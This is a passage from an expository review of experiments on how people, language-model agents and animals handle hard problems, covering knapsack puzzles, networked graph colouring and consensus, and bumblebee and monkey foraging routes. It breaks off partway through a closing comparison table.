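The average gain per move soon fell to zero, but people kept searching and submitted after 172 seconds on average. Murawski and Bossaerts say this violates the economic principle that people stop when further effort no longer benefits them. However, people could not easily tell that they had nothing left to gain, because it is hard to check that a selection is the best. More time would probably not have helped much, since almost everyone submitted before the four-minute limit.

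People tended to start with the items that had the most value for their weight. One obstacle was that they rarely removed a wrong item they had added early on. Different people got stuck on different selections. Each person examined only 3.6 per cent of the possible selections on average, but the 20 together examined 42.1 per cent, and for each puzzle at least one of them found the best selection.

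### Three scores for the same attempts

The score of 97.4 per cent looks better than it is, because even a random full knapsack was worth 85.3 per cent of the best value. On a scale where random packing scores 0 and the best selection scores 1, people scored

(97.4 − 85.3) / (100 − 85.3) = 0.82.

The room above the average person therefore depends on the measure:

| Measure | Average person | Best possible | Room left |
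|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the best value | 97.4% | 100% | 2.6 points |
| Position between random and best | 0.82 | 1 | 0.18 |
| Attempts that found the best selection | 37.4% | 100% | 62.6 points |

The first row matters most to a shopper on a budget, and a machine could add little there. The last row matters when an almost correct answer is useless, as in a satisfiability puzzle, where an assignment must meet every condition.

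Getting close to the best possible value also becomes easier as the number of items grows. Someone who packs items in order of value per kilogram, starting with the highest, and stops at the first one that doesn't fit, falls short of the best possible value by at most the value of that item. If the bag already holds 400 items of similar value, the shortfall is at most about a quarter of 1 per cent. Coming close to the best value is therefore weak evidence of skill at hard problems.

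Among the eight puzzles, people tended to come closest to the best value on those where the fewest found the best selection (a correlation of 0.84).

### Sahni-k and the failure of greedy choice

The greedy rule packs items in order of value per unit of weight and skips any that don't fit. In the earlier example of a 10 kg bag, it packs the 6 kg item worth £66, which leaves no room for either 5 kg item. If someone first packs one of the 5 kg items, the rule adds the other and reaches the best total, £100.

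Sartaj Sahni's algorithm for the knapsack problem generalises this trick. It tries every possible starting set of k items and completes each one using the greedy rule. The Sahni-k of a puzzle is the smallest k for which the algorithm finds the best selection, so the £100 puzzle has a Sahni-k of 1.

Bossaerts, Yadav and Murawski (2018), in *Uncertainty and computational complexity*, give an example with ten items and a capacity of 265. The items below are in order of value per unit of weight:

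| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 31 | 141 | 46 | 30 | 74 | 105 | 119 | 160 | 59 | 71 |
| Weight | 21 | 97 | 32 | 21 | 52 | 75 | 86 | 116 | 43 | 54 |

The greedy rule packs A to E, which weigh 223 and are worth 322. That leaves room for 42 units, and the lightest remaining item weighs 43. The best selection is B, E and H, which weighs exactly 265 and is worth 375. Sahni's algorithm gets there in stages:

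| Items chosen first (k) | Starting sets | Best value found | Share of the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 322 | 85.9% |
| 1 | 10 | 367 | 97.9% |
| 2 | 45 | 372 | 99.2% |
| 3 | 120 | 375 | 100% |

This puzzle therefore has a Sahni-k of 3. One well-chosen first item brings the total to within about 2 per cent of the best, but reaching the best requires a search through combinations. The second-best selection (A, C, D, F and H) is worth 372, less than 1 per cent below the best, but it shares only H with the best selection. A person who has found the second-best must still take out four items and put in two to reach the best.

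Bossaerts and colleagues report that in the 2016 experiment, about 77 per cent of people solved puzzles with a Sahni-k of 0, but only about 7 per cent solved those with a Sahni-k of 4. Each figure comes from a single puzzle, according to the list in *Not so smart?* (Bowman, Coghill and colleagues, 2023). People also could not rank the items in the Sahni-k 4 puzzle by value per unit of weight, which may have made it harder for a reason other than its Sahni-k.

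### Constrainedness and phase transitions

Sahni-k measures difficulty for one particular algorithm. Another measure, constrainedness, does not depend on the algorithm and applies to yes-or-no versions of a problem. For the ten items above, one such question is whether any selection that fits is worth at least a given target. A target of 300 is easy to confirm, because the greedy rule reaches 322. A target of 500 is easy to rule out, because no item is worth more than 1.48 per unit of weight, so 265 units cannot be worth more than about 391. Targets of 374 and 376 are much harder because they lie between 322 and 391, where neither shortcut gives the answer. Only one selection reaches 374, and none reaches 376.

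Random satisfiability puzzles show the same pattern. In 3SAT, each condition names three variables, as in MAX-3SAT, but all the conditions must be met. Each one rules out one assignment in eight. Five variables have 32 possible assignments, so the expected number that meet all of m random conditions is

32 × (7/8)ᵐ.

Random satisfiability puzzles with five variables and three variables per condition have on average about 8.4 solutions when there are 10 conditions, 1.3 when there are 24 and 0.3 when there are 35. Most puzzles with 10 conditions can be solved, about half with 24 can, and most with 35 cannot. The shift from mostly solvable to mostly unsolvable becomes more abrupt as the number of variables grows, and in very large puzzles it happens at about 4.27 conditions per variable. Researchers call this a phase transition, by analogy with water freezing. Computers usually determine quickly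 whether a puzzle can be solved if it is far from the transition, and they need the most steps on average close to it.

Yadav, Sardina and colleagues (2018), in *Phase transition in the knapsack problem*, describe a similar transition for knapsack puzzles. It depends on the knapsack's capacity as a share of the items' total weight, and on the target value as a share of their total value. The average time people spent on a puzzle also peaked near the transition.

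Constrainedness predicts the average difficulty of many random puzzles, but not the difficulty of a particular one. Instance complexity does this by measuring how close the target is to the best attainable value. For a knapsack it is

|target − best attainable value| / total value of all items,

and a smaller number means a harder puzzle. The ten items are worth 836 in total, so instance complexity is 0.09 for a target of 300, 0.15 for 500 and about 0.001 for 374 or 376. Its drawback is that someone must solve the optimisation problem before they can calculate it.

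### Yes-or-no puzzles with a handful of parts

*Task-independent metrics of computational hardness predict human cognitive performance* (Franco, Doroc and colleagues, 2022) tested these measures on three problems. In the satisfiability task, 24 people saw a row of light bulbs, each with three switches, and decided whether some setting of the switches would turn on every bulb. In the travelling salesperson task, another 23 people decided whether a map had a tour within a given length. They could click from city to city and see the distance so far. The knapsack results came from an earlier experiment, in which people could only look at the items.

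| Puzzle | Size | Possible answers | Time limit | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3SAT | 5 variables | 32 assignments | 110 s | 87% |
| TSP | 20 cities | about 6 × 10¹⁶ tours | 40 s | 85% |
| Knapsack | 6 items | 64 subsets | 25 s | 83% |

In all three tasks, people were less accurate on puzzles near the phase transition. They also spent longer on those puzzles in the two tasks where they could choose when to answer. Instance complexity accounted for 74 per cent of the variation in accuracy between TSP puzzles and 47 per cent between knapsack puzzles, but only 17 per cent between satisfiability puzzles. Every solvable puzzle in the satisfiability task has an instance complexity of zero, so the measure cannot distinguish between them.

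The researchers had used pilot tests to choose the number of variables or cities and the time limit so that people would get about 85 per cent of the satisfiability and TSP answers right. The similar accuracies therefore do not show that the problems are equally hard for people. The sizes of the puzzles are more informative. People made about as many errors on satisfiability puzzles with five variables, which have 32 possible settings, as on maps with 60 million billion tours, even though they had almost three times as long for the satisfiability puzzles.

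Guessing also scores 50 per cent on a yes-or-no question. If people knew some answers and tossed a coin for the rest, accuracies of 83 to 87 per cent would mean they knew only 66 to 74 per cent of the answers.

The design of the tasks explains part of this weakness. In the satisfiability task, the researchers discouraged trial and error by allowing only 20 clicks, too few to step through all 32 assignments. In the knapsack task, people saw the target for only 22 seconds and had to do the arithmetic in their heads. Many could probably have checked every case with pencil and paper and a few more minutes.

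The TSP task was also easier than the number of tours suggests. On half of the maps, the length limit was about 16 per cent above or below the length at which half of random maps have a short enough tour. When the limit was generous, one reasonable tour was usually enough to answer yes, and people are good at drawing those.

Franco, Bossaerts and Murawski (2024), in *The neural dynamics associated with computational complexity*, scanned the brains of 20 people as each made 56 knapsack decisions. Individual scores ranged from 48 to 95 per cent correct, with an average of 78, and people again did worse near the transition. Late in the solving period, harder puzzles produced more activity in the anterior insula and the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, regions that earlier research had linked to uncertainty and mental effort. The researchers had expected a difference from the start but found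 none in the first five and a half seconds. People may therefore discover that a puzzle is hard by working on it, although a scan of 20 people could miss a small early effect.

### More effort, stress and practice

If people missed the best selection because they lacked motivation, stimulants might help. Bowman and colleagues gave 40 people the same eight puzzles as in the 2016 experiment, in four sessions at least a week apart. Before each session, participants took a placebo or one of three drugs: methylphenidate (sold as Ritalin), dextroamphetamine or modafinil. Neither the participants nor the experimenters knew which one they had taken.

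Across all sessions, people found the best selection 50.3 per cent of the time, more often than in 2016, perhaps because they saw the same puzzles several times. The drugs did not significantly change this rate, but they lowered the average value of people's selections by about 0.3 per cent of the best possible value. People worked harder, spending about 29 seconds longer per attempt on methylphenidate and 19 seconds longer on dextroamphetamine, but each move added less value. Their first full knapsack also shared fewer items with the best one, which suggests that their search had become more random.

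More recent work suggests that performance varies with stress and age. *Carsten Murawski's research overview* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which people with higher levels of the stress hormone cortisol did worse on both easy and hard knapsack puzzles. In another study, adults aged 65 and over did worse than those aged 18 to 35, especially on easier puzzles, despite taking longer. A third study found that people became more confident during a session without getting better.

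Most of the other experiments tested only people aged 18 to 35, so their averages may be too high for adults in general. They are also a poor guide to the best human performance, since none of the volunteers had trained for weeks or been selected for their skill. Players in the Chilean tour championship improved through repeated attempts with feedback, and similar training might make people much better at knapsack puzzles.

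### Tours without a usable map

Knapsack puzzles differ from tour drawing in many ways besides lacking a picture. Yadav, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *How Well Can Humans Approximate Optimality in Computationally Hard Problems?*, made a closer comparison by removing the useful picture from the TSP itself. They calculated travel times from the real positions of ten cities, then showed the cities in new random positions. The 24 participants knew that the map was misleading and had to rely on the travel times. They had 90 seconds per puzzle and could undo their choices.

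Participants found the shortest tour in only 4 per cent of attempts. Each tour's score was the shortest possible length divided by the tour's length, so the best score was 1. Participants averaged 0.83, equivalent to a tour about 21 per cent too long, while random tours averaged 0.55. The WeChat players' tours of ordinary ten-city maps were only 6.2 per cent too long on average and took 3.5 seconds, compared with about 65 seconds for the participants here.

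The mathematical problem is the same in both cases, so most of people's skill must depend on seeing where the cities are. Part of the difference may come from the display, since people had to read the times for 45 links and a misleading map may be worse than none. But a computer can find the shortest tour of ten cities as easily from a table of travel times as from a map.

The same people also scored 0.69 on ten-city puzzles with random travel times and 0.87 on finding the shortest route between two cities within a cost limit. The scores follow the order in which efficient methods can guarantee good approximations, and Yadav and colleagues conclude that the theory predicts human performance. But those guarantees concern worst cases as puzzles grow larger, and a computer can solve any of these puzzles exactly.

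There are also simpler explanations. On 19 of the 24 puzzles with a cost limit, the best route visited only three cities, including the start and the end. Random tours also scored lower when the travel times were random, 0.37 against 0.55. On a scale where a random tour scores 0 and the shortest scores 1, people scored about 0.61 with scrambled positions and 0.51 with random times, so part of the difference comes from the random-time puzzles having worse tours to choose from.

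### The order and the level of difficulty

Franco and colleagues conclude that the same measures of hardness describe the performance of both computers and people, so difficulty comes partly from the puzzle itself. This is the best experimental support for the idea that people and machines face a common limit. In a November 2024 talk, *Quantifying the computational hardness of optimal decision-making*, Franco extended the work to measures based on how the value of a knapsack changes between similar selections. Together, these measures explained a significant share of the variation in people's performance.

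The agreement is clearest for averages over many random puzzles and weaker for the eight puzzles that Murawski and Bossaerts used. Bowman and colleagues counted the steps a general-purpose solver needed for each of the eight and found a correlation of only 0.20 between that count and Sahni-k, the measure that best predicted human success. The solver needed the fewest steps, 1,117, on a puzzle with a Sahni-k of 3, and the most, 25,961, on one with a Sahni-k of 2. The correlation is very uncertain with only eight puzzles, but a puzzle that is hard for people can be easy for a particular program.

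Even if puzzles ranked in exactly the same order of difficulty for people and programs, the ranking would not show how much faster one is than the other. If a person needs 50 seconds for an easy puzzle and 100 for a hard one, and a program needs one millisecond and two, both take twice as long on the hard puzzle, but the program is 50,000 times faster on each.

Computers far outperform people on knapsack puzzles. Franco and colleagues measured the difficulty of their puzzles by counting the solver's steps, because computing time at these sizes was largely overhead. *Solving Hard Instances from Knapsack and Bounded Knapsack Problems* (2026) reports that a much faster specialised program solved random puzzles with 10,000 items exactly in about 1.5 milliseconds on average when values and weights were unrelated. On another type of puzzle with 10,000 items, the program took under 2 milliseconds,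 while an older solver called COMBO took about 0.9 seconds. The volunteers in 2016 spent almost three minutes on 10 or 12 items and usually missed the best selection.

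## Experiments with networks of people colouring graphs and reaching consensus

In the experiments described so far, each person worked alone, usually with the whole puzzle in view, even when researchers later combined people's complete tours. Since 2005, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania have split each problem among the members of a group. Each person controls the colour of one node in a network and can change it at any time. In most experiments, people see only their own colour and their neighbours' colours, and they cannot talk. In a colouring task, every node must differ from all its neighbours, and in a consensus task, all nodes must match. Usually everyone earns money if the whole network reaches the goal in time, and nobody does otherwise.

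### Colouring with 38 people

Kearns, Suri and Montfort (2006), in *An Experimental Study of the Coloring Problem on Human Subject Networks*, ran 38 colouring experiments with students. Each experiment used a network of 38 people and had a five-minute limit. Participants had only as many colours to choose from as the network needed. The groups succeeded in 31 of the experiments, with a mean time of 82 seconds and a median of 44.

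Four of the networks were based on a ring. The other two grew by preferential attachment, in which each new node links to two or three existing nodes and is more likely to pick those with many links. This produces a few highly connected hubs. The researchers also ran a simple program on each network. It picks a random node that has a conflict and gives it a colour that none of its neighbours has, or a random colour if no such colour exists. The average times below count each failure as 300 seconds.

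| Network | Colours | Solved by people | Average time | Colour changes by the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 2 | 5 of 6 | 144 s | 378 |
| Ring with 5 extra links | 2 | 7 of 7 | 121 s | 687 |
| Ring with 20 extra links | 2 | 6 of 6 | 66 s | 8,265 |
| Ring with two leaders | 2 | 7 of 7 | 41 s | 8,797 |
| Hubs, two links per new node | 3 | 2 of 6 | 220 s | 1,744 |
| Hubs, three links per new node | 4 | 4 of 6 | 155 s | 4,703 |

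Extra links on the ring made the task easier for people but harder for the program. The order of difficulty can therefore differ between people and programs, as with some of the knapsack puzzles. The program is still much faster, because a computer can make 8,797 colour changes in a fraction of a second.

In some experiments, everyone could see the whole network. This helped on the ring networks, which have only two correct colourings, and groups quickly settled on one. On the hub networks, all four 38-person groups with a full view failed, while six of the eight with a local view succeeded. Kearns and colleagues suggest that the full view overloaded people or distracted them from their own neighbours. Four groups are too few to be sure that a full view makes the task harder, but it does not guarantee success.

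Israeli, McCubbins and colleagues (2010) describe paid experiments on networks that need only two colours. McCubbins's group also found that adding links made colouring easier.

### How hard the networks are for one solver

Colouring a network with the fewest possible colours is NP-hard, and so is approximating that minimum, but none of the six networks in the 2006 experiments is a hard instance.

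The ring networks need only two colours. A single solver can colour the whole network in one pass by making any node red, its neighbours green, their neighbours red, and so on.

The hub networks are almost as easy. If each new node joined two existing ones, the solver can remove every node in turn, always choosing one with at most two links left. Such a node always exists, because the newest remaining node has at most two links. The solver then puts the nodes back in reverse order and colours each one as it returns. Each has at most two coloured neighbours at that point, so at least one of the three colours is free. The same method works with four colours if each new node joined three existing ones.

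A person with a pencil and a drawing of the network could follow either method. In *From “In” to “Over”*, individual volunteers solved three kinds of network problem with a view of the whole network, and the researchers described their performance as impressive. Seven of the 38 groups therefore failed because 38 people had to find a solution together without being able to agree on a plan, not because the problem is NP-hard.

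### A colouring that nobody can improve alone

Even a group of four can get stuck. Ann, Ben, Cara and Dev stand in a line, and each must choose one of two colours so that neighbours differ. Ann is red, Ben and Cara are green, and Dev is red, so the only conflict is between Ben and Cara. If Ben switches to red, he matches Ann instead of Cara and gains nothing. Cara has the same problem with Dev. Ann and Dev have no conflicts, so if people change colour only when this reduces their own conflicts, the group stays stuck.

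Now suppose Ann changes to green at random:

| | Ann | Ben | Cara | Dev | Conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck | red | green | green | red | 1 |
| Ann moves at random | green | green | green | red | 2 |
| Ben responds | green | red | green | red | 0 |

Ann's move makes things worse for a moment, but it gives Ben a reason to switch, and his switch solves the problem. This works only if Ben reacts before Ann changes back. Too many random moves would break up good colourings as fast as people found them.

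People make such moves on purpose. In the 2006 experiments, participants who had no conflict created one 181 times, and many said afterwards that they wanted to shake up a group that seemed stuck. Simulated annealing, the randomised search that earlier experimenters used on tours, relies on the same idea.

### Colouring and consensus on the same networks

A more direct test of whether NP-hardness matters is to give a group an NP-hard task and a trivial one on the same network. Judd, Kearns and Vorobeychik (2010), in *Behavioral dynamics and influence in networked coloring and consensus*, did this with 36 students and 18 networks, using colouring as the NP-hard task and consensus as the trivial one. Consensus is trivial for a single solver that can see the whole network, because it can make every node red.

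The networks started as a chain of six fully linked groups (cliques) of six people, with a single link from each clique to the next. The researchers then moved a share of the links, ranging from none to all, to random places. The 36 people in a network had three minutes for each task, with the minimum number of colours needed for colouring and nine colours for consensus. They solved all 18 colouring tasks and 17 of the 18 consensus tasks.

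On the most clustered networks, consensus took significantly longer than colouring, although colouring is the NP-hard task. As the researchers moved more links, colouring became slower and consensus faster. The people in a clique can work out their colouring almost independently of other cliques. In consensus, the people in each clique quickly agree on a colour, but different cliques settle on different colours. Someone who links two cliques still sees five neighbours with their own clique's colour and at most two with another, so following the majority keeps the network divided. Jones and Winkeler (2026) count such stuck states in *Counting Strict Gridlock on Graphs* to measure how much a network hinders consensus.

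The minimum number of colours can fall as the cliques break up, which may explain part of the change in colouring times. But a simple simulated rule, in which each node picks the colour with the fewest immediate conflicts, reproduced the general pattern for both tasks. The pattern therefore seems to depend on local decisions and the shape of the network rather than on how hard the task is for a single solver.

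Conflicting interests make consensus harder still. Kearns, Judd and colleagues (2009), in *Behavioral experiments on biased voting in networks*, paid 36 students only if all of them agreed on red or blue within one minute, but some earned more for red and others more for blue. The groups reached agreement in 55 of 81 games:

| Game | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Evenly split preferences, random links | 11 of 27 |
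| Evenly split preferences, network with hubs | 20 of 27 |
| Minority preference held by the hubs | 24 of 27 |

The minority's colour won all 24 successful games of the last kind. Hubs therefore helped groups agree, although hub networks were the hardest to colour in 2006. Across all games, groups agreed least often when both sides had strong preferences (14 of 27 games) and most often when only one side did (22 of 27).

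### Software players that sometimes move at random

If groups fail because they get stuck, a little randomness should help. Shirado and Christakis (2017), in *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, tested this with 4,000 people recruited online. Each group had five minutes to colour a 20-node network with hubs, using three colours. In most games, simple programs (bots) replaced three of the people. Every 1.5 seconds, a bot switched to the colour least common among its neighbours, unless it already had that colour. Some bots instead chose a colour at random 10 or 30 per cent of the time.

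These were the results with bots at the three best-connected nodes, with unsolved games counted as 300 seconds:

| Three best-connected nodes | Solved | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| People | 20 of 30 | 232 s |
| Bots, never random | 12 of 20 | 171 s |
| Bots, 10% random | 17 of 20 | 103 s |
| Bots, 30% random | 10 of 20 | 298 s |
| Fixed colours from a known solution | 18 of 20 | 133 s |

Bots that never moved at random reduced the number of conflicts, but the conflicts that remained lasted longer. Bots that moved at random 30 per cent of the time created too many new conflicts. Bots that moved at random 10 per cent of the time worked about as well as fixing three nodes in advance at correct colours, which requires knowing a solution to the whole network. They also changed how people played, including people not directly linked to a bot.

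This benefit is probably real, but the evidence for it is weaker than the table suggests, and the effect may be smaller. The researchers tested nine combinations of randomness and position, and only this one differed significantly from people alone (P = 0.015). If bots had no effect, nine independent tests would still produce at least one result that strong about one time in eight. According to the study's supplementary information, groups with bots at random or poorly connected nodes solved 67 of 120 games, a lower share than people alone. However, the result became stronger after the researchers allowed for some networks having many more correct colourings than others.

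In *Random choices facilitate solutions to collective network coloring problems by artificial agents*, Jones, Pauls and Fu (2021) ran a simulation without people and also found that occasional random choices can help, depending on how the agents make them and on the population.

### Language models in the same tasks

Several recent studies replaced the human players with language models, with a separate copy of the model at each node. In *AgentsNet* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025), the copies exchanged messages with their neighbours for a few rounds and then chose a colour. On networks of 4 to 16 nodes, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved 62 per cent of the colouring tasks, while several models almost always reached consensus. On networks of 100 nodes, an older model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, had a success rate close to zero on every task.

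These colouring tasks were easier than the human ones because the models had one more colour than the largest number of neighbours any node had, so every node could find a free colour. Rachmut, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Symbolic Guidance for LLM Agents in Distributed Multiagent Coordination*, also tested three colours, which removes this guarantee, on networks of 16 nodes. The models made mistakes, but so did an ordinary program limited to the same small number of message rounds. Part of the difficulty therefore comes from the limited communication and would affect any agent.

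Identical agents have an additional problem if they all move at once. If every node is red and every copy reasons in the same way, they all switch to green, then all switch back to red, and keep repeating this. *LoopBench* (Parsaee, Talebirad and colleagues, 2025) tested this on rings of 3, 5 and 11 nodes with two colours, where one conflict is unavoidable. Weaker models kept switching. OpenAI's o3 learned to wait a turn, but a simple program that updated each node with 30 per cent probability stayed closer to the minimum number of conflicts on all three rings. In a small additional test, GPT-5.1 proposed using the nodes' identification numbers to decide which nodes should move, a standard solution in computer science.

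The closest match to the human consensus games is *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann, 2026). It had 36 agents, two colours, conflicting preferences and up to 50 rounds. Six open models, most of them from 2024, agreed in only 165 of 2,160 games. ChatGPT 5.6-sol agreed in 129 of 180:

| Network | No messages | Messages to neighbours |
|---|---|---|
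| With hubs | 28 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Small world (clusters with shortcuts) | 23 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Chain of nine cliques of four | 0 of 30 | 18 of 30 |

In 2009, people with evenly split preferences agreed in 20 of 27 games on networks with hubs, so ChatGPT may already be better at this. The comparison is loose, because the networks differed and people had one minute, whereas ChatGPT had 50 rounds. ChatGPT also made better use of messages, often passing on what was happening further away in the network. In *Does communication help people coordinate?* (2017), chatting with neighbours did not help groups of 20 people agree, although chatting with the whole network did.

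Without messages, however, ChatGPT failed every time on the chain of cliques. It followed the local majority very consistently, which is how a network of cliques gets stuck. The students in the 2010 experiment reached consensus on at least two of the three unaltered chains of cliques, but they had no conflicting preferences.

People also seem better than language models at sticking with a choice when that helps their group coordinate. Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj (2026), in *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*, compared groups of people with groups of models in a game where each player picks a number and the sum must match a hidden target. After each round, players learned whether the sum was too high or too low, and in some games also by how much. In groups of 10 or more, when players knew the size of the error, 19 per cent of people kept the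 same number throughout a game, which made the others' task easier, while none of the models did. People also improved more from game to game. But some models needed fewer rounds than people when they learned only the direction of the error, and all the models in the study were older ones.

### Whether a machine would escape the difficulty

A machine that is given the whole network and controls every node doesn't have to coordinate with anyone. It can colour any network from the 2006 experiments almost instantly, and it can reach consensus without any search. Such a machine is much faster and more reliable than a human group. But much of this gap would disappear if one person in the group could see the whole network and tell everyone else what to do, so the groups' results are a poor measure of the best human performance at colouring.

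Teams of AI agents that each have only local information also have trouble coordinating. *Silo-Bench* (2026) measures how much of a single agent's success rate is lost when a team has to coordinate, and reports that success fell as teams grew, with a sharp drop beyond 20 agents. Giving each agent more information can remove much of the problem. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024), each agent saw everyone's current choice, and groups of up to about 1,000 copies of GPT-4 Turbo could agree. The paper compares this with an estimate of the size of informal human groups, not with people doing the same task.

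Agents that can exchange messages and follow a common plan can also do much better than the human groups. Suppose each agent on a ring of 38 has a different number. In each round, every agent tells its neighbours the lowest number it has seen so far and how many links away the agent with that number is. No agent is more than 19 links from another, so after 19 rounds they all know their distance from the lowest-numbered agent. Those at an even distance then choose red and the others choose green, which solves the ring. The same method solves the other two-colour networks.

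If information moves one link per round, it needs at least 19 rounds to travel the 19 links, whether the agents are people or machines. But a round can take ordinary software a few milliseconds and a person several seconds. People could follow the same plan if the rules let them talk, so the machine's advantage here is speed rather than a better method for solving NP-hard problems. A large network with barely enough colours could be hard even for a single solver that sees the whole network, and none of the experiments tested how well groups of people colour such a network.

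## Studies of animals visiting many feeding sites

Many animals feed at several places on one trip and save energy by keeping the trip short. To test how well they choose their routes, biologists set out a few food sites and record the order in which an animal visits them. A bumblebee has a tiny brain, no language and no view of all the sites from above, so its routes help show how much ability it takes to find a short tour.

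In an experiment reported in 1973, Emil Menzel carried young chimpanzees around their enclosure while he hid fruit at 18 sites, and then released them. Gallistel and Cramer (1996) recount in *Computations on Metric Maps in Mammals* that the chimpanzees collected food from as many as 18 sites in one rapid trip. Their routes looked short and did not follow the path along which Menzel had carried them. There are 18! (about 6.4 × 10¹⁵) possible orders for visiting 18 sites. However, Menzel never computed the shortest routes, so his results don't show how often the chimpanzees found them.

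### Bumblebees on five and six flowers

In *Bees do not use nearest-neighbour rules for optimization of multi-location routes*, Lihoreau, Chittka and colleagues (2011) tested eight bumblebees in a room about 9 metres by 7. Each of six artificial flowers held a sixth of the sugar solution that a bee could carry, so a bee had to visit all six to fill up, in any of 720 possible orders. The shortest trip, which a bee could fly in either direction, was 24.6 metres. Always flying to the nearest unvisited flower gave a trip of 33.8 metres.

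Each bee made 80 trips. On average, the bees first flew the shortest route after about 27 trips and used it on 21 per cent of all trips, compared with 0.3 per cent if they had visited the flowers in random order. They flew the nearest-flower route on 0.3 per cent of trips. These figures ignore return visits to flowers that a bee had already emptied. With those visits included, the bees flew 56 per cent further than necessary on their last ten trips, down from 166 per cent on their first ten.

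*Radar Tracking and Motion-Sensitive Cameras on Flowers* (Lihoreau, Raine and colleagues, 2012) describes an outdoor version of the experiment, run by many of the same researchers. They placed five flowers in a regular pentagon with sides of 50 metres, too far apart for a bee to see one from another. All seven bees settled on the shortest of the 120 possible orders as their usual route, four flying it clockwise and three anticlockwise. They first flew it after about 18 trips and used it on 27 per cent of trips, compared with the 1.7 per cent expected if they had chosen orders at random. Radar showed that experienced bees flew 458 metres on their last trip, 47 per cent further than the shortest route of 312 metres. One newcomer flew 1,953 metres on its first trip.

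Bees do not always benefit from taking the shortest route. In another experiment, reported in *Trade-off between travel distance and prioritization of high-reward sites in traplining bumblebees*, Lihoreau, Chittka and colleagues (2011) added one especially rich flower. Bees visited it first when this made the route 18 per cent longer, but gave priority to short distances when the increase was 42 per cent.

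### Learning a route by trial and error

The 2012 researchers explained the bees' routes with a model that never compares all 120 orders. It works as follows:

1. From each place, the bee can fly to any other, but it is more likely to choose a near neighbour.
2. During the trip, it adds up the straight-line distances between the places it visits.
3. If it has visited every flower, it compares the total with its shortest complete trip so far.
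4. If the new trip is shorter, every link in it becomes more likely in future.

The model in *A Simple Iterative Model Accurately Captures Complex Trapline Formation by Bumblebees* (Reynolds, Lihoreau and Chittka, 2013) also strengthens the links between sites when a trip equals the shortest so far, so repeating the best route reinforces it.

For example, number the flowers 1 to 5 around the pentagon, with 1 and 5 closest to the nest. Suppose a bee at flower 2 starts with a weight of 6 for each neighbour (flowers 1 and 3) and a weight of 1 for flower 4, flower 5 and the nest. The chance of each move is its weight divided by the total, so the bee flies on to flower 3 with a probability of 6/15, or 40 per cent. Each successful trip doubles the weights of the links in it. The table follows an invented series of five trips, with lengths calculated from the layout of the field experiment:

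| Trip | Order | Length | Effect | Chance of 2 to 3 afterwards | Chance of 2 to 4 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | 40% | 7% |
| 1 | 1-2-3-5-4 | 392 m | First record | 57% | 5% |
| 2 | 1-3-2-4-5 | 374 m | New record | 55% | 9% |
| 3 | 1-2-3-5-4 | 392 m | None | 55% | 9% |
| 4 | 1-2-3-4-5 | 312 m | New record | 71% | 6% |
| 5 | 1-2-3-4-5 | 312 m | Equals record | 83% | 3% |

The second trip strengthens the link from 2 to 4, which is not part of the shortest route. The fourth trip is shorter, and the link from 2 to 4 then weakens because the better link strengthens. The bee has to remember only one trip length and how strongly it favours each link.

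Simulated bees settled on the shortest route after about 20 to 25 trips. A rival model, which shuffled the order of the flowers at random and kept any improvement, needed about 100 trips to find it. The researchers based their own model on the behaviour of the same seven bees it matched, so the close fit is weak evidence. Reynolds and colleagues compared it with five other data sets and found broad agreement. But to match bees in small flight rooms, they had to lower the strengthening factor from 2 to about 1.1. They suggest that bees are less motivated to improve a route when detours add only a few metres.

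### Going to the nearest site

A simpler explanation for short routes is that animals always go to the nearest site they have not yet visited. Gallistel and Cramer note that with six sites or fewer, this rule finds the shortest route in most cases, and its routes are rarely more than 25 per cent longer than the shortest. In the pentagon the rule gives the shortest route, so we cannot tell from the bees' final routes there whether they followed the rule or learned the route. The 2012 researchers rejected the rule as a complete explanation because the bees skipped a nearer flower on about half of the trips on which they visited all five.

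In *Continuous Radar Tracking Illustrates the Development of Multi-destination Routes of Bumblebees*, Woodgate, Makinson and colleagues (2017) moved the five feeders so that always flying to the nearest unvisited one no longer gave the shortest route. Only one of six bees ever visited the feeders in the shortest order, on 15 of its 47 trips, and two bees never visited all five. Over half of all flights between places went to the closest one. With practice, the bees' average trip fell from 1,016 metres to 539, mainly because they explored less and flew straighter. The order of their visits did not become more efficient.

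Other bee experiments also suggest that success depends on the layout. Reynolds and colleagues describe a 2007 study by Kazuharu Ohashi's team with ten flowers, which can be visited in about 3.6 million orders. Three of six bees settled on the shortest route when the nearest flower was usually straight ahead, but none of five did when reaching it required a turn.

In 2007, Gibson, Wasserman and Kamil tested pigeons on three to five points on a screen, which allow at most 120 orders. *Multi‐Step Routes of Capuchin Monkeys in a Laser Pointer Traveling Salesman Task* (Howard and Fragaszy, 2014) reports that the pigeons' routes were shorter than random ones but longer than those given by the nearest-site rule. When the pigeons had to choose one of the best 66 per cent of routes, they improved to about the level of the rule. People did better than the rule but did not always find the shortest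 route.

Wild vervet monkeys in Uganda gave different results on two layouts. Teichroeb (2015), in *Vervet monkeys use paths consistent with context‐specific spatial movement heuristics*, put banana slices on six platforms in a layout based on that of the six-flower bee experiment. The monkeys did not have to return to the start. Lone monkeys took the shortest path from their starting platform in 40 per cent of 276 trials. On average, their paths were about 15 per cent longer than the shortest path. (The paper prints this as "1.15%", but its distances in metres show it is a ratio.) Two adult males accounted for 254 of these trials, so the results are weak evidence about vervets in general.

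Most of the shortest paths in that layout also followed the convex hull. Teichroeb and Smeltzer (2018), in *Vervet monkey (Chlorocebus pygerythrus) behavior in a multi-destination route*, therefore rearranged the platforms into a Z, where the shortest path usually differs from both the path along the hull and the path given by the nearest-site rule. In 615 trials by 17 monkeys, 1.5 per cent of paths followed the hull and 55 per cent followed the nearest-site rule.

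| Experiment | Possible orders | Shortest route | Shortest route by chance | Nearest-site route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bees, six flowers indoors | 720 | 21% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
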